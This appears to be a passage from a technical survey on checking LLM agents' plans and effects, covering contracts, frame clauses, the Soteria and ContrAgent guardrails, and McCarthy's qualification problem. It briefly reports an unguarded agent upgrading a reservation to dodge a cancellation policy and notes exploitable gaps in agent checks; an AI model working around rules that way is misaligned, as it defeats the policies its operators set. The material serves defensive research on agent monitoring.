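Checking takes time and money. Proving the facts in a kernel took so much computing time that Fikes designed the search to avoid testing any table entry twice. A single failed fact can rule out several kernels, as frozen writes do in the migration. Checking also adds computation for language-model agents. With gpt-oss-20b, CGAP used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary agent. In RunAgent, checking a step with ten relevant constraints takes twenty model calls per attempt.

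Checking an assumption against the world can take longer than reasoning about it. Checking disk space takes a moment, but comparing all the customer records means reading both databases in full. It makes sense for the executor to repeat quick checks before every step and save slow ones for steps that are hard to reverse. In the migration, it would run the full comparison just before the switch.

More checks also lead to more false alarms. Kernels avoid some of these because they leave out facts that no longer matter. If the disk fills up after the backup is complete, the executor continues, since no later kernel includes a condition on disk space. But a condition can be stricter than the plan needs. If a program records a login in the old database, the condition that writes are frozen fails, even though no customer record has changed.

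False alarms are a bigger problem when a language model does the judging. Suppose 95 out of 100 steps succeed, and the judge is wrong about 18% of both successes and failures. It will catch about four of the five failures but also reject about seventeen steps that succeeded, so about four out of five alarms will be false. The 82% agreement that Aghzal and colleagues found doesn't show how the judge's errors divide between missed failures and false alarms, so the real share of alarms that are false could be higher or lower.

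An executor that acts on a false alarm may repeat a step that worked, such as buying a ticket or charging a customer. CGAP reduces this risk by blocking an identical call after a rejected result, as long as the inputs and recorded conditions have not changed.

### Changes between the check and the action

An assumption can become false after the executor checks it. For example, the executor confirms at 2:00 that writes are frozen and starts copying, but at 2:10 the billing program adds its charges. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

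Shakey's designers mostly avoided the problem of changes the robot didn't cause, because little else moved in its rooms. In *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (1972), Fikes, Hart and Nilsson acknowledged that research had so far concentrated on single robots pursuing single goals in static environments. CGAP has a similar limitation, because it updates its record of the world only from its own observations and from rules about its tools. If another program switches off cellular service, CGAP won't detect the change until it checks again or a call fails.

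More frequent checks shorten the gap. For this reason, Armesto and Kolb require a travel agent to use flight availability less than 15 minutes old, but a seat can still sell within that time. Closing the gap requires action by the system that holds the data. For example, an airline can hold the fare while the agent decides, and a database can lock its records during the copying. The agent needs permission for either, as it would to impose the freeze itself.

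Without a lock, the executor can check the transaction log after copying and transfer any changes it missed. It then has to check the log again, because more changes may have arrived in the meantime. Each pass is usually shorter than the last, but a charge can still arrive between the final check and the switch unless the old database blocks writes during that interval.

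## Can software contracts make expected effects checkable?

An executor can check a step's assumptions to see whether the step can work, but afterwards it must also check whether the step had its expected effects and whether it changed anything else. Programmers face the same questions about the parts of a program, and some use *contracts* to answer them. Contracts are checkable statements of what a component requires and what it guarantees if those requirements are met.

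### Hoare triples

In 1969 Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out axioms and rules of inference for proving what a program does. Programmers now write the basic statement of his system as

{P} C {Q}

and call it a *Hoare triple*. It means that if P is true before the command C starts, Q will be true when C finishes. For example, if x is 3 before a program adds 1 to it, x is 4 afterwards. The triple doesn't promise that C will finish, so a copying job that hangs forever never violates its postcondition.

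A programmer can chain triples. For example, {P} back up {Q} and {Q} copy {R} together imply {P} back up, then copy {R}. The middle condition Q, like the kernel before the copying, includes both the backup and the freeze on writes. The programmer therefore has to prove that making a backup leaves the freeze in place, which STRIPS assumed.

### What the caller and the supplier owe

Bertrand Meyer built these ideas into a programming method, *design by contract*, and a language, Eiffel. The code that calls a routine (a named piece of a program) must make the routine's precondition true. The routine must then make its postcondition true. The routine therefore need not handle improper calls, and the caller need not recheck the result. A contract can also include an *invariant*, a condition that holds before and after every public call but may fail briefly while a routine is running.

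Contracts use the same true-or-false expressions as the rest of the program, so a computer can check them as it runs. A failed precondition means the caller is at fault, and a failed postcondition means the supplier is. *Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a program that stores a list of measurements. One routine adds a number to the list and requires that the number isn't negative. Another routine copies a whole list by adding its numbers one at a time. If it tries to add −5, the precondition fails at once and the copying routine is at fault. Without the contract, −5 would stay in the list until some later calculation went wrong.

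The same example shows how little a postcondition can guarantee. After a number is added, the contract requires only that the list isn't empty. If the list already held ten numbers, a routine that did nothing would pass.

### A contract for copying the records

Here is a contract for step 2 of the database migration, in which `before` means the value just before the step:

```
copy_records(source, target)

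  requires
    a backup of source exists
    writes to source are frozen
    target is reachable
    target.customers is empty

  ensures
    every record in source.customers appears
    exactly once in target.customers, unaltered

  changes only
    target.customers

  so, for everything else x:
    x = before(x)
```

If the executor starts copying while the billing program is still writing, it has broken a precondition, and the missing charges are not the copying tool's fault. If all four requirements hold and ten customers are missing afterwards, the tool is at fault. If the planner had forgotten to require an empty table and the copying produced duplicates, the tool would have failed its postcondition, but the mistake would be the contract author's, because the contract required a result the tool couldn't deliver.

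The migration could also have an invariant, such as "every order belongs to a customer in the same database". The migration might copy orders before their customers, so the executor should test the invariant only before and after the step.

### Frame clauses and their cost

The last part of the contract is a frame clause, which limits what else the tool may change. Without it, a tool could copy every record correctly, delete the product catalogue from the new database, and still satisfy the contract. A postcondition covers only the changes its author thought of. Someone has to compare everything the postcondition leaves out with its earlier state to find undeclared side effects.

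That comparison can take far more work than testing the postcondition. Suppose the new database has 200 tables and the copying should change one of them. To test the postcondition, the executor reads the customer table in both databases. To test the frame clause, it must record the contents of the other 199 tables beforehand and compare them afterwards. Reading the transaction log takes less work, because the work grows with the number of changes rather than the size of the database. But the log covers only that database, so it wouldn't show that the tool had also sent 12,000 customers a welcome email.

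A strict frame clause also raises false alarms. Copying uses disk space and adds entries to the log, so "nothing else changes" is never true. The planner has to list such incidental changes as acceptable. Other programs may legitimately change other tables during the two hours of copying, and the executor can distinguish their changes from the tool's only if the log records which login made each one.

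Permissions can replace part of the check. If the copying tool's login can write only to the customer table, nobody needs to check whether the tool changed the other 199 tables. A verifier can also prove the frame clause from the tool's code. In Dafny, a programming language with an automated verifier, the programmer lists what a routine may modify, and the verifier rejects code that could modify anything else. This requires the tool's code, which an agent's owner often doesn't have when another company runs the tool.

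### Do programmers write contracts, and do they help?

Estler and colleagues examined 21 open-source projects in Eiffel, C# and Java. In most of them, more than a third of the routines and classes had a contract. The contracts changed less often than the code they described, which eases the worry that annotations will go out of date. Preconditions tended to have more clauses than postconditions, so programmers described what a routine needs in more detail than what it does.

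These projects are far from typical. The researchers excluded any project with contracts on fewer than 5% of its elements, and only 6 of the 44 projects that officially used Java's contract notation had enough contracts and revisions to qualify. Microsoft Research was the main developer of four of the C# projects, and several projects in the sample are tools for verifying programs. Estler and colleagues acknowledge that the overwhelming majority of software has no formal specification.

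Meyer, one of Estler's co-authors, disputes that programmers are unwilling to write contracts. In *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017), he cites a study by Chalin as evidence that they do write them when they have a notation and a method for it. Both claims can be true, since most programmers use languages that offer neither the notation nor the method.

The evidence on faults concerns *assertions*, which are conditions that a programmer expects to hold at some point in the code and that the program tests there. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball (2006), in *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality*, studied two commercial components at Microsoft. Microsoft's *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths* reports that code with more assertions had fewer defects, and that the team had looked for code whose developers used assertions heavily and uniformly.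 According to Kochhar and Lo, a later study of C and C++ programs by Casalnuovo and colleagues found that assertions had a small effect on defects.

Neither result shows that adding assertions to a program will remove faults from it. The developers who write most of a file may add more assertions because they understand it well, and they would have made fewer mistakes in it anyway. *How the Experience of Development Teams Relates* describes earlier work that linked code ownership to assertions in this way. Programmers may also add assertions to code that has already failed, which could make assertions look less effective than they are. In all these studies, people chose to write the assertions. A language model that must fill in an "expected effects" field for every step may produce conditions that are true but useless, such as the condition that a list isn't empty.

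### Checks around calls to language models

Developers of AI agents write many checks, but these often miss what matters. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 40 popular open-source agent systems in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* and found 496 places where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. They treated each as a Hoare triple with the model as the command.

Missing checks don't appear in the code, so the researchers needed an independent standard to compare the code against. One AI agent described what each call was for, without mentioning how the code worked. Another agent read only that description and listed the constraints the call needed, each with an example of a failure it would prevent. A third agent, which never saw that list, extracted the constraints the code enforced. A final agent compared the two lists, and three of the researchers reviewed the results.

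The code failed to fully satisfy 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints, and 72% of the postconditions. Although 82% of the places had checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% satisfied their whole expected contract. Programs tended to check that a reply had the right form, but not that its content was acceptable. For instance, the coding agent Goose accepted tool names that it had never offered to the model.

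Weng and colleagues also graded how firmly a program enforces a constraint. In the migration, the developer could write "do not change the old database" in the prompt, have the software reject any call that would change it, or give the agent a read-only login. The prompt fails whenever the model makes a mistake or obeys an attacker. The software check fails only if it has a bug. With the read-only login, the agent can't break the constraint. Only a quarter of the constraints that needed this last kind of protection had it.

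The 63% figure overstates the danger, since many of the gaps would only cause a failed run or a worse answer. The researchers traced 1,697 gaps and judged 290 of them exploitable. In 114 of these, enforcing the missing constraint would have blocked or narrowed the attack. The 114 gaps came from 60 underlying flaws, of which the researchers triggered 38. Some of these flaws could be triggered without an attacker. In all five runs, for example, the assistant JARVIS chose a tool from an empty list of candidates because the model had invented an identifier that happened to exist elsewhere. Small code changes stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases, and 23 of these changes had no known bypass.

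The percentages depend partly on which constraints the researchers listed, and other analysts might have listed somewhat different ones. The 38 working exploits and their fixes are stronger evidence that enforcing a postcondition in code can prevent harm.

### Checking a plan before it runs

Weng and colleagues looked at single calls. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, applied contracts to whole plans. Their system, Soteria, uses two kinds of specification. A *tool contract* has a precondition on a tool's inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. A payment tool, for instance, may require a positive amount and guarantee that it returns a confirmation number. A *policy specification* is a rule about the sequence of calls. One airline rule forbids cancelling a reservation if the passenger has already flown part of it:

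∀c ∈ Cancel, ∃d ∈ NoFlown: d ≺ c ∧ d.reservation = c.reservation ∧ d.result = true

In words, before every cancellation *c*, a check *d* on the same reservation must have confirmed that no flight had been flown. Other rules trace where data came from, as CGAP does. For example, a refund amount must derive from an earlier lookup of the reservation.

Soteria's planner, a language model, writes each plan as a *guarded transition system*, a flowchart precise enough for a program to analyse. Each state is a stage of the work, and each transition between states makes at most one tool call. A *guard* is a condition that determines which transition the plan may take.

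Suppose a customer wants to cancel reservation RES123, and the airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. The planner proposes to look up the reservation, calculate the hours since booking, cancel if the answer is 24 or less, and otherwise refuse. The plan never checks whether the customer has already flown.

Before any tool runs, Soteria uses Dafny to check three properties of the plan:

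- **Tool contracts.** Every call must satisfy the tool's precondition. At each state *s* the verifier keeps a formula Σ(*s*), which describes everything it knows at that point from earlier results and guards. For a call with precondition P behind a guard *g*, it must prove Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ P.
- **Progress.** The plan must not get stuck. The guards "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover every case. If the planner had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would have no way forward, and the verifier would reject the plan.
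- **Policy compliance.** Every possible path through the plan must obey every policy specification.

The cancellation plan fails the third check. For the proof, the verifier keeps an imaginary log of the calls along each path. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the log contains a call to Cancel but no call to NoFlown, so the rule is false. Soteria sends this error back to the planner, which may revise the plan up to eight times. If some rules remain unproven after that, Soteria uses its best plan and warns the executor about those rules.

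A program called SpecMonitor then monitors the run, because the plan may be only partly verified and the executor, another language model, may depart from it. Before each call, SpecMonitor adds the proposed call to the record of earlier ones and blocks it if the result would break a rule. If the executor tries to cancel RES123 too early, it receives a message naming the missing check and listing the remaining steps of the plan. After each call, SpecMonitor tests the tool's postcondition. If that fails, Soteria stops the whole run, because its proofs relied on the tool's contract being correct.

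By default the executor may make calls that aren't in the plan, as long as they break no rule. A strict mode allows only the planned calls. If the customer also asks about a second reservation, strict mode blocks a harmless lookup.

### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with four language models. Two benchmarks simulate customer service for an airline and a shop, and the third, Toolathlon, involves long jobs with files and documents. The four alternatives were an agent with no guardrail, one in which a language model judged each call, and two that checked rules only at runtime. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule, for Soteria and the best alternative.

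| Model | Airline: Soteria / best alternative | Shop: Soteria / best alternative | Toolathlon: Soteria / best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 / 50.0 | 35.1 / 20.2 | 11.6 / 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0 / 36.0 | 45.6 / 38.6 | 16.3 / 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 / 30.0 | 56.1 / 31.6 | 9.3 / 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 / 56.0 | 90.4 / 46.5 | 18.6 / 11.6 |

Soteria broke no rules in any of these runs. Part of its advantage came from getting the model to act. In the shop tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without a guardrail often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. When a plan named the next action, the model carried it out.

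On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 finished 18.6% of the tasks under Soteria, compared with 30.2% without a guardrail if broken rules don't count against it. Whether enforcing the rules is worth finishing fewer tasks depends on the rules. Some of Toolathlon's are fairly mild, such as requiring the agent to read a file back after writing it.

The main results come from a single attempt at each task. When He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three revisions of each plan instead of eight, Soteria completed an average of 50.8% of tasks and the best alternative 48.0%. Soteria still broke no rules, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so its advantage in completed tasks at that setting could be due to chance.

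An ablation on the airline tasks added Soteria's parts one at a time:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success, violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44%, 13 | 32%, 27 |
| Verification added | 46%, 10 | 32%, 24 |
| Reusable sub-plans added | 50%, 12 | 38%, 22 |
| SpecMonitor added | 60%, 0 | 62%, 0 |

Verifying the plan in advance barely helped on its own, and most of the improvement came when the researchers added the runtime monitor. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent completed 62% of tasks both with and without the monitor, counting those where it broke rules, but it stopped breaking rules once the monitor was added. The ablation didn't include a monitor without a plan, so it can't show how much the plan helped the agent recover from blocked calls.

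Verification can catch omissions earlier than blocking can. A monitor can stop a forbidden call, but it can't detect a missing step, such as reading a file back, until the task is over. A verifier can require that step in the plan from the start.

Sub-plans, which are already verified procedures for jobs such as cancelling or refunding, made verification much easier. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed within the eight revisions, compared with 38 of 60 without.

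Soteria writes a new plan whenever the customer says something, which makes conversations expensive. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost 12.5 cents, about four times as much as with no guardrail. With Claude Opus 4.6 the cost rose from 32 to 80 cents. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria cut Claude Opus 4.6's cost from 97 to 43 cents per task because the agent wasted fewer steps.

### Conformance to which rules?

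The perfect conformance score doesn't show that the formulas are right, because He and colleagues counted violations of the same formulas that SpecMonitor enforces. A monitor that works correctly would score 100% with any formulas. A language model drafted the formulas from the written policies, and the researchers validated them by hand, which took a few hours for each benchmark. While auditing the results, they corrected some formulas and added missing ones.

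Their two formulas on cancellation can miss a workaround that, by their own account, the policy doesn't permit. In their example, an agent without a guardrail upgraded a reservation to business class, because the airline lets business-class passengers cancel, and then cancelled it. The formulas accept any reservation that an earlier lookup showed to be in business class, so an agent that upgraded the cabin, looked up the reservation again and checked for flown flights would satisfy both.

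Soteria's tool contracts also have no frame clause, since they cover only a tool's inputs and outputs. If the cancellation tool returned a cancelled reservation but also cancelled the passenger's other trip, its postcondition would still hold.

### Dividing blame between agent and environment

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that supervises an agent's calls directly, without a plan. Its contracts separate an *assumption* about the agent's environment from a *guarantee* about the agent's behaviour. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and guarantee that the agent gives refunds only after approval and only up to 42 dollars. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of 50 dollars, ContrAgent blocks it before any money moves.

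If the assumption fails, the agent is no longer responsible under the contract. This assigns blame fairly, but it wouldn't protect the customer records in a migration whose freeze had failed. So when ContrAgent runs live, it also intervenes if an assumption fails, for instance by withholding a bad tool result from the agent. It can check recorded traces against the same contracts too, which makes them useful for audits.

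Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on simulated customer service in seven fields, using Google's gemini-2.5-flash. Without supervision, the agent completed 91% of the permitted tasks but correctly refused only 32% of the forbidden ones. With ContrAgent, the figures were 90% and 98%. A second language model that judged every call stopped forbidden tasks equally well, but it let the agent complete only 24% of the permitted ones. Putting the rules in the prompt worked fairly well until the researchers switched to a weaker model, when correct refusals fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%.

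It did less well on old recordings from 23 models, where the same contracts caught about 75% of the unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the missed runs to rules the contracts didn't cover. A language model helped write these contracts too, and people inspected them before use. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where Xiao and Liu work.

In another of their tests, the conformance score depended heavily on one rule. They applied contracts to recorded customer-service conversations by Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model, and measured how often it completed a task four times out of four without breaking a rule. It never did, and nearly all of its otherwise successful conversations broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. When the researchers ignored that rule, the rate rose from zero to between 19% and 59%, depending on the field.

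### Where the comparison with programs breaks down

In *A few notes on Tony Hoare's 1969 paper*, Tušil quotes Hoare's opening claim that programming is "an exact science", because anyone can in principle deduce from a program's text what it will do. Nobody can do this for a language model. Its replies can vary from run to run, and text from a stranger can change them. Weng and colleagues conclude that a postcondition on a model's reply holds only where the surrounding program checks it.

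This also weakens the idea of blame. A programmer can find and fix the bug when an ordinary routine breaks its postcondition, but when a model breaks one, the best response may be to ask again. Soteria lets a plan hand a decision to a model subject to a condition, such as choosing flights that each have enough seats. The verifier assumes the condition holds when it checks the plan, and the software tests it during the run. If the test fails, the software retries a limited number of times and then stops.

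An ordinary postcondition usually concerns the program's own memory, which the program can read directly. An agent's effects are in databases, inboxes and bank accounts, and a tool's output is only a report about them. The executor can check the effects directly, as in Toolathlon's rule about reading files back, but that requires another call and sometimes another permission. The check may also come too late to prevent the effect, as when CGAP checks after a call or ContrAgent withholds a tool's result.

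Finally, some expected effects cannot be written as formulas. A company may want a reply to a complaint to be polite, accurate and responsive to what the customer asked. Code can confirm that the reply contains the right order number and refund amount, but only a person or another model can judge the rest. If a model does the judging, it is also a supplier with no guaranteed postcondition.

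## Can a plan list everything it takes for granted?

The contract for copying customer records lists four preconditions, but a critical reader can soon think of more. For example, the copying tool's login must not expire halfway through, the new database must accept the accented letters in customers' names, and nobody may restart the server during the two hours. If the planner adds these, the reader can think of others.

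John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, named this difficulty the *qualification problem* in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977).

### Rowboats and potatoes

McCarthy gives this rule as an example: if people get into a boat on one shore, the boat moves to another shore and they get out, then they are on the other shore. He calls the rule too rigid to be true, because a rowboat may have a leak or no oars. Someone can add those conditions, but a critic may then point out that a diesel boat won't run if a passing hawk drops cow dung into its exhaust stack.

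Three years later, McCarthy's *Circumscription* listed more conditions for using the rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. With enough such conditions, the rule becomes almost impossible to apply, yet anyone can still think of one that is missing.

The best-known example is a potato in a car's tailpipe, which Thielscher traces to McCarthy in *The Qualification Problem*. A blocked tailpipe stops the engine from starting, but drivers never check for a potato. If "no potato in the tailpipe" were an ordinary precondition, a driver would have to confirm it before every trip. Even checking wouldn't guarantee that the tailpipe was clear, because somebody could put a potato in while she walked to the driver's door.

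A planning rule with a short list of preconditions is false in some cases. But the executor can never confirm every item on a long list before it acts, and its first checks are out of date by the time it finishes the last. Shakey's planner could use short lists because, as Thielscher notes, the robot worked in a closed environment without unexpected disturbances.

### Assuming that nothing is wrong

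McCarthy wanted programs to reason that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it. Taken literally, this is a tautology, so the program also needs a rule for when to assume that nothing is wrong. McCarthy's rule, *circumscription*, is to assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts the program has.

In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1985), McCarthy gathers the obstacles under a single predicate, *Ab*, for "abnormal". Here is a rule of that kind for step 3 of the migration, which switches the application over to the new database:

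Works(*s*) ⇔ Copied(*s*) ∧ Reachable(*s*) ∧ Frozen(*s*) ∧ ¬Ab(switch, *s*)

In words, the switch works in situation *s* exactly when the records are copied, the new database is reachable, writes to the old one are frozen, and nothing is abnormal about the switch. The planner can then add any obstacles it knows about, one at a time. For example, a database proves its identity to other programs with a certificate, and an application may refuse to connect once the certificate has expired:

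Expired(*s*) ⇒ Ab(switch, *s*)

Suppose the executor has confirmed the three ordinary preconditions at time *t*, and knows nothing about the certificate. Its information is consistent with three possibilities:

- The certificate is valid, nothing else is wrong, and the switch works.
- The certificate is valid, something else is wrong, and the switch fails.
- The certificate has expired, and the switch fails.

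Ordinary logic doesn't settle whether the switch will work or something abnormal will prevent it. Circumscription keeps only the possibilities in which as little as possible is abnormal, so the planner concludes that the switch will work. For the same reason, it concludes that the certificate is valid, although nobody has checked it.

Adding the fact Expired(*t*) rules out the first two possibilities. The planner then withdraws its conclusion and predicts that the switch will fail, without anyone having to rewrite the rule for the switch.

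Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because any conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows after more are added. Logicians call this property *monotonicity* and reasoning without it *non-monotonic*.

McCarthy's 1985 definition amounts to the following, where *A* stands for all the planner's facts and rules, and *Z* for the other predicates that may vary, such as Works and Expired:

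*A*(Ab, *Z*) ∧ ¬∃Ab′, *Z*′ [*A*(Ab′, *Z*′) ∧ Ab′ ⊊ Ab]

The first part requires the facts and rules to be true, and the second requires that no alternative satisfies them with a strictly smaller set of abnormal things. Someone has to choose what belongs in *Z*. If Expired could not vary, circumscription would still rule out the second possibility, but it could not choose between the first and the third, because they differ on whether the certificate has expired. The planner could then conclude only that the switch will work if the certificate is valid. McCarthy called his own way of recording the choice of *Z* somewhat unsatisfactory.

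He also makes abnormality apply to one aspect of a thing at a time. A penguin is abnormal in that it can't fly, but it can still be normal in having feathers. Similarly, an expired certificate should make the planner doubt the switch but not the backup.

### A conjecture about the list

Circumscription doesn't find missing obstacles. McCarthy describes its conclusions as conjectures that the program has taken all the relevant facts into account.

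McCarthy illustrates this with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. A solver proposes using a bridge half a mile upstream, then a helicopter, since the puzzle doesn't exclude either. When told the proper solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. People solving a puzzle assume by convention that nothing relevant exists beyond what the text and common knowledge imply. At a real river, McCarthy writes, one would treat the same conclusion only as a hypothesis. A program that has made a plan on this basis can carry it out at once or, more cautiously, look for further facts first.

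A database migration is much more like the real river. The planner has no guarantee that the request mentions the nightly billing program.

McCarthy's main objection to using probabilities instead of a blanket assumption of normality is that people usually settle on the normal interpretation before they have thought of bridges or sea monsters, so they have no set of possibilities to assign probabilities to. In *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem*, Tenenberg partly avoids this problem by having the agent record how often an action succeeds when certain known preconditions hold. If 194 of 200 earlier switches worked once the records were copied and the database was reachable, the planner can predict a 97% chance of success. The other 3% covers every unlisted cause of failure, including ones that nobody has identified. But the figure applies only if the new job resembles the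 old ones, and a reviewer can't use it to decide what to check.

### When minimising abnormality goes wrong

The simple version of circumscription fails when one action creates an obstacle for another. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, demonstrates this with the potato. Suppose somebody first tries to put a potato in the tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. Nothing suggests that the first action will fail, so a sensible program should predict that the potato goes in and the engine doesn't start. Minimising abnormality leaves two possibilities:

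| | Putting the potato in | Starting the engine | What is abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected result | Succeeds | Fails because of the potato | Starting the engine |
| Anomalous result | Fails for no reason | Succeeds | Putting the potato in |

Each contains one abnormality, and neither set of abnormal things is a subset of the other, so circumscription keeps both. The program can conclude only that one of the two actions will fail. Logicians call each complete way of making the facts true a *model*, and Thielscher calls models like the one in the second row *anomalous models*. In a similar example about a robot that can glue a block to a table, he finds no action that is possible in every minimal model, so the robot can't count on being able to do anything.

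The same error could let a bad migration plan pass an automatic check. Suppose the planner adds a step before the switch that blocks all outside connections to the new database, including the application's, which would make the switch fail. A program that simply minimises abnormality would allow that the blocking step might fail for no known reason and the switch might work, so it couldn't prove that the plan will fail.

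Thielscher argues that the simple method goes wrong because it ignores causes. The potato explains why the engine won't start, but nothing explains a failure to put the potato in. He therefore treats an abnormality as a condition that can change over time, like the position of a box. The program starts with no abnormalities except those it has evidence for. After that, an abnormality appears only if something causes it, and it persists until something removes it. A potato in the tailpipe causes a clogged pipe, which makes starting the engine abnormal. Nothing causes the attempt to insert the potato to fail, so the method rules out the anomalous model.

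An earlier method, *chronological ignorance*, also gives the right answer in the potato example, by preferring normality at earlier times over normality at later ones. Thielscher rejects it because it can't handle actions with uncertain results. In one of his examples, a driver parks in a neighbourhood where somebody puts potatoes in tailpipes. The parked car may or may not end up with a potato in its tailpipe, and a planner should allow for both outcomes.

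Thielscher's theory also covers failures that nobody expected. The program first looks for an explanation among the abnormalities it knows. If the switch fails, for example, it would consider an expired certificate before a failure with no explanation. Thielscher calls the unexplained kind "miraculous" and takes it as a sign that the program's knowledge of the world is incomplete. He also distinguishes an obstacle that makes an action impossible from one that only prevents its usual effect. If the agent has lost its permission to change the configuration setting, it gets an error. If a programmer wrote the old database's address directly into the application's code, the agent can change the setting but the application will go on using the old database, and an executor that waits for an error message would miss the failure.

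### Rules about the whole system

In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith shorten the lists in another way. The planner works out what an action would do if nothing blocked it, then checks the result against general constraints on the domain. If the result violates one, the action is blocked. The planner therefore doesn't need a full list of qualifications for each action. In *Possible Worlds and the Qualification Problem*, they link each action to the constraints that could block it, so the planner doesn't have to check the rest.

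For the migration, a useful constraint would be that all programs that change customer records must use the same database. After step 3, the application would use the new database while the billing program still used the old one. The planner would predict that this breaks the constraint and reject the step, even though billing isn't part of the rule for the switch. The same constraint would also prevent moving the billing program on its own.

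This saves a lot of writing when many actions can go wrong in the same way, but it solves a narrower problem than McCarthy's. Thielscher points out that conditions derived from such constraints are ordinary preconditions, which a planner must prove for a plan to be correct. McCarthy was concerned with conditions that a planner may assume without proof. The constraint also can't help a planner whose model leaves out the billing program.

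Neither solution makes a list of assumptions complete. Thielscher's gives a program a consistent way to draw and revise conclusions from an incomplete list, and Ginsberg and Smith's lets one line of the list replace many.

### What a reviewer can expect from a list

Requiring a planner to state *all* its assumptions would be a mistake. The planner could technically comply by writing "nothing else prevents the plan from working", which gives the reviewer no useful information. It could also write two hundred lines, and the reviewer would then have to find the important assumption, that writes are frozen, among others about the power supply and accented letters.

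Despite the qualification problem, a planner should list the frozen writes. McCarthy showed that some condition will always be missing, but that is no reason to omit a known condition that often fails.

McCarthy's 1985 paper describes a useful convention for interpreting what people leave unsaid. If a customer orders a birdcage and the builder leaves off the top, the customer can refuse to pay, even though he never said his bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin and the builder adds a top, the customer has to pay for it, because he should have said that the bird couldn't fly. With this convention, both sides know which facts they need to state. It would still work if most customers kept penguins, though they would have to say so more often.

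A similar convention could govern annotated plans. If a plan didn't mention something, the reviewer would be entitled to assume that the planner knew of nothing unusual about it, and the planner would have to state anything it knew that departed from normal. This works only if both sides agree on what is normal. A planner that has mostly seen test databases may treat it as normal for nobody to be writing to them, while the administrator of a web shop that takes orders all night would expect writes at any hour.

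Some facts don't need to be on the list because the executor can find them out in time. McCarthy notes that an experienced air traveller rarely asks in advance how to get between gates when changing planes, because he trusts that there will be signs to follow when he arrives. A migration plan can likewise leave the exact name of a configuration setting until step 3, if the executor can look it up then. Leaving the freeze until then would be too late, because the charges would already be missing from the copy.

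### Choosing the assumptions that matter

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed *assumption-based planning* for organisations that make long-term plans under uncertainty. In this method, planners single out each assumption that could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime and whose failure would change the plan. They give each one a *signpost*, an observable sign that the assumption is failing or about to fail.

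Here is the rule applied to the migration:

| Assumption | Would its failure change the plan? | Could it plausibly fail? | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes to the old database are frozen | Yes, the copy would miss new charges | Yes, the shop and the billing program run at night | A new entry in the old database's transaction log |
| The application takes the database's address from one setting | Yes, step 3 might have no effect | Yes, especially in old software | The old address appears elsewhere in the code |
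| The new database's certificate is valid | Yes, the application might refuse to connect | Yes, certificates expire | An expiry date before or soon after the switch |
| There is enough disk space for the backup | Yes, step 1 would fail | Yes | Free space close to the expected size of the backup |
| Customers are stored in alphabetical order | No, the copying works in any order | Yes | None needed |
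| The building doesn't burn down in the next two hours | Yes | Hardly | None needed |

The first four belong in the plan. The original annotations included the freeze and the disk space but omitted the other two. They also included the assumption that the new database is reachable. That assumption passes both tests, and its warning sign is a failed test connection. McCarthy's sea monster and the hawk would both fail the plausibility test.

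An executor can watch the warning signs even when it can't observe the assumption itself, as with the freeze. The best signs appear before the assumption fails. An expiry date gives the administrator days to renew a certificate, but a new log entry appears only after the freeze has failed.

Assumption-based planning also calls for two kinds of action. *Shaping actions*, such as pausing the billing program for the night, make an assumption more likely to hold. *Hedging actions*, such as keeping the old database ready so that the application can return to it, prepare for the assumption to fail. Both may need permissions that the plan doesn't yet request, so a reviewer who asks for either kind of action has to review the plan's permissions again.

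The word "plausibly" makes the rule vague. The threshold for listing an assumption should depend on the harm if it fails as well as the likelihood. A one-in-a-thousand chance of having to repeat the copying isn't worth listing, but the same chance of losing every customer record probably is. Small risks also add up. If a planner leaves out fifty assumptions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%.

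A more serious weakness is that a planner can apply the two tests only to assumptions it has identified. Expired certificates probably appear many times in a language model's training data, so it can list valid certificates as an assumption for almost any migration. It can't list an assumption about one company's billing schedule unless somebody supplies the schedule or the model looks it up.

Models may also miss more general conditions. In the ToolSandbox tests, an ordinary agent did much better once its prompt included the rules about device settings, which suggests that it had not already worked them out. This evidence comes from one small model and is indirect, because the score measures whether the agent completed its tasks, not whether it noticed a missing condition. A direct test would remove a necessary fact from a task and record whether the model asked for it, stated an assumption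 or carried on.

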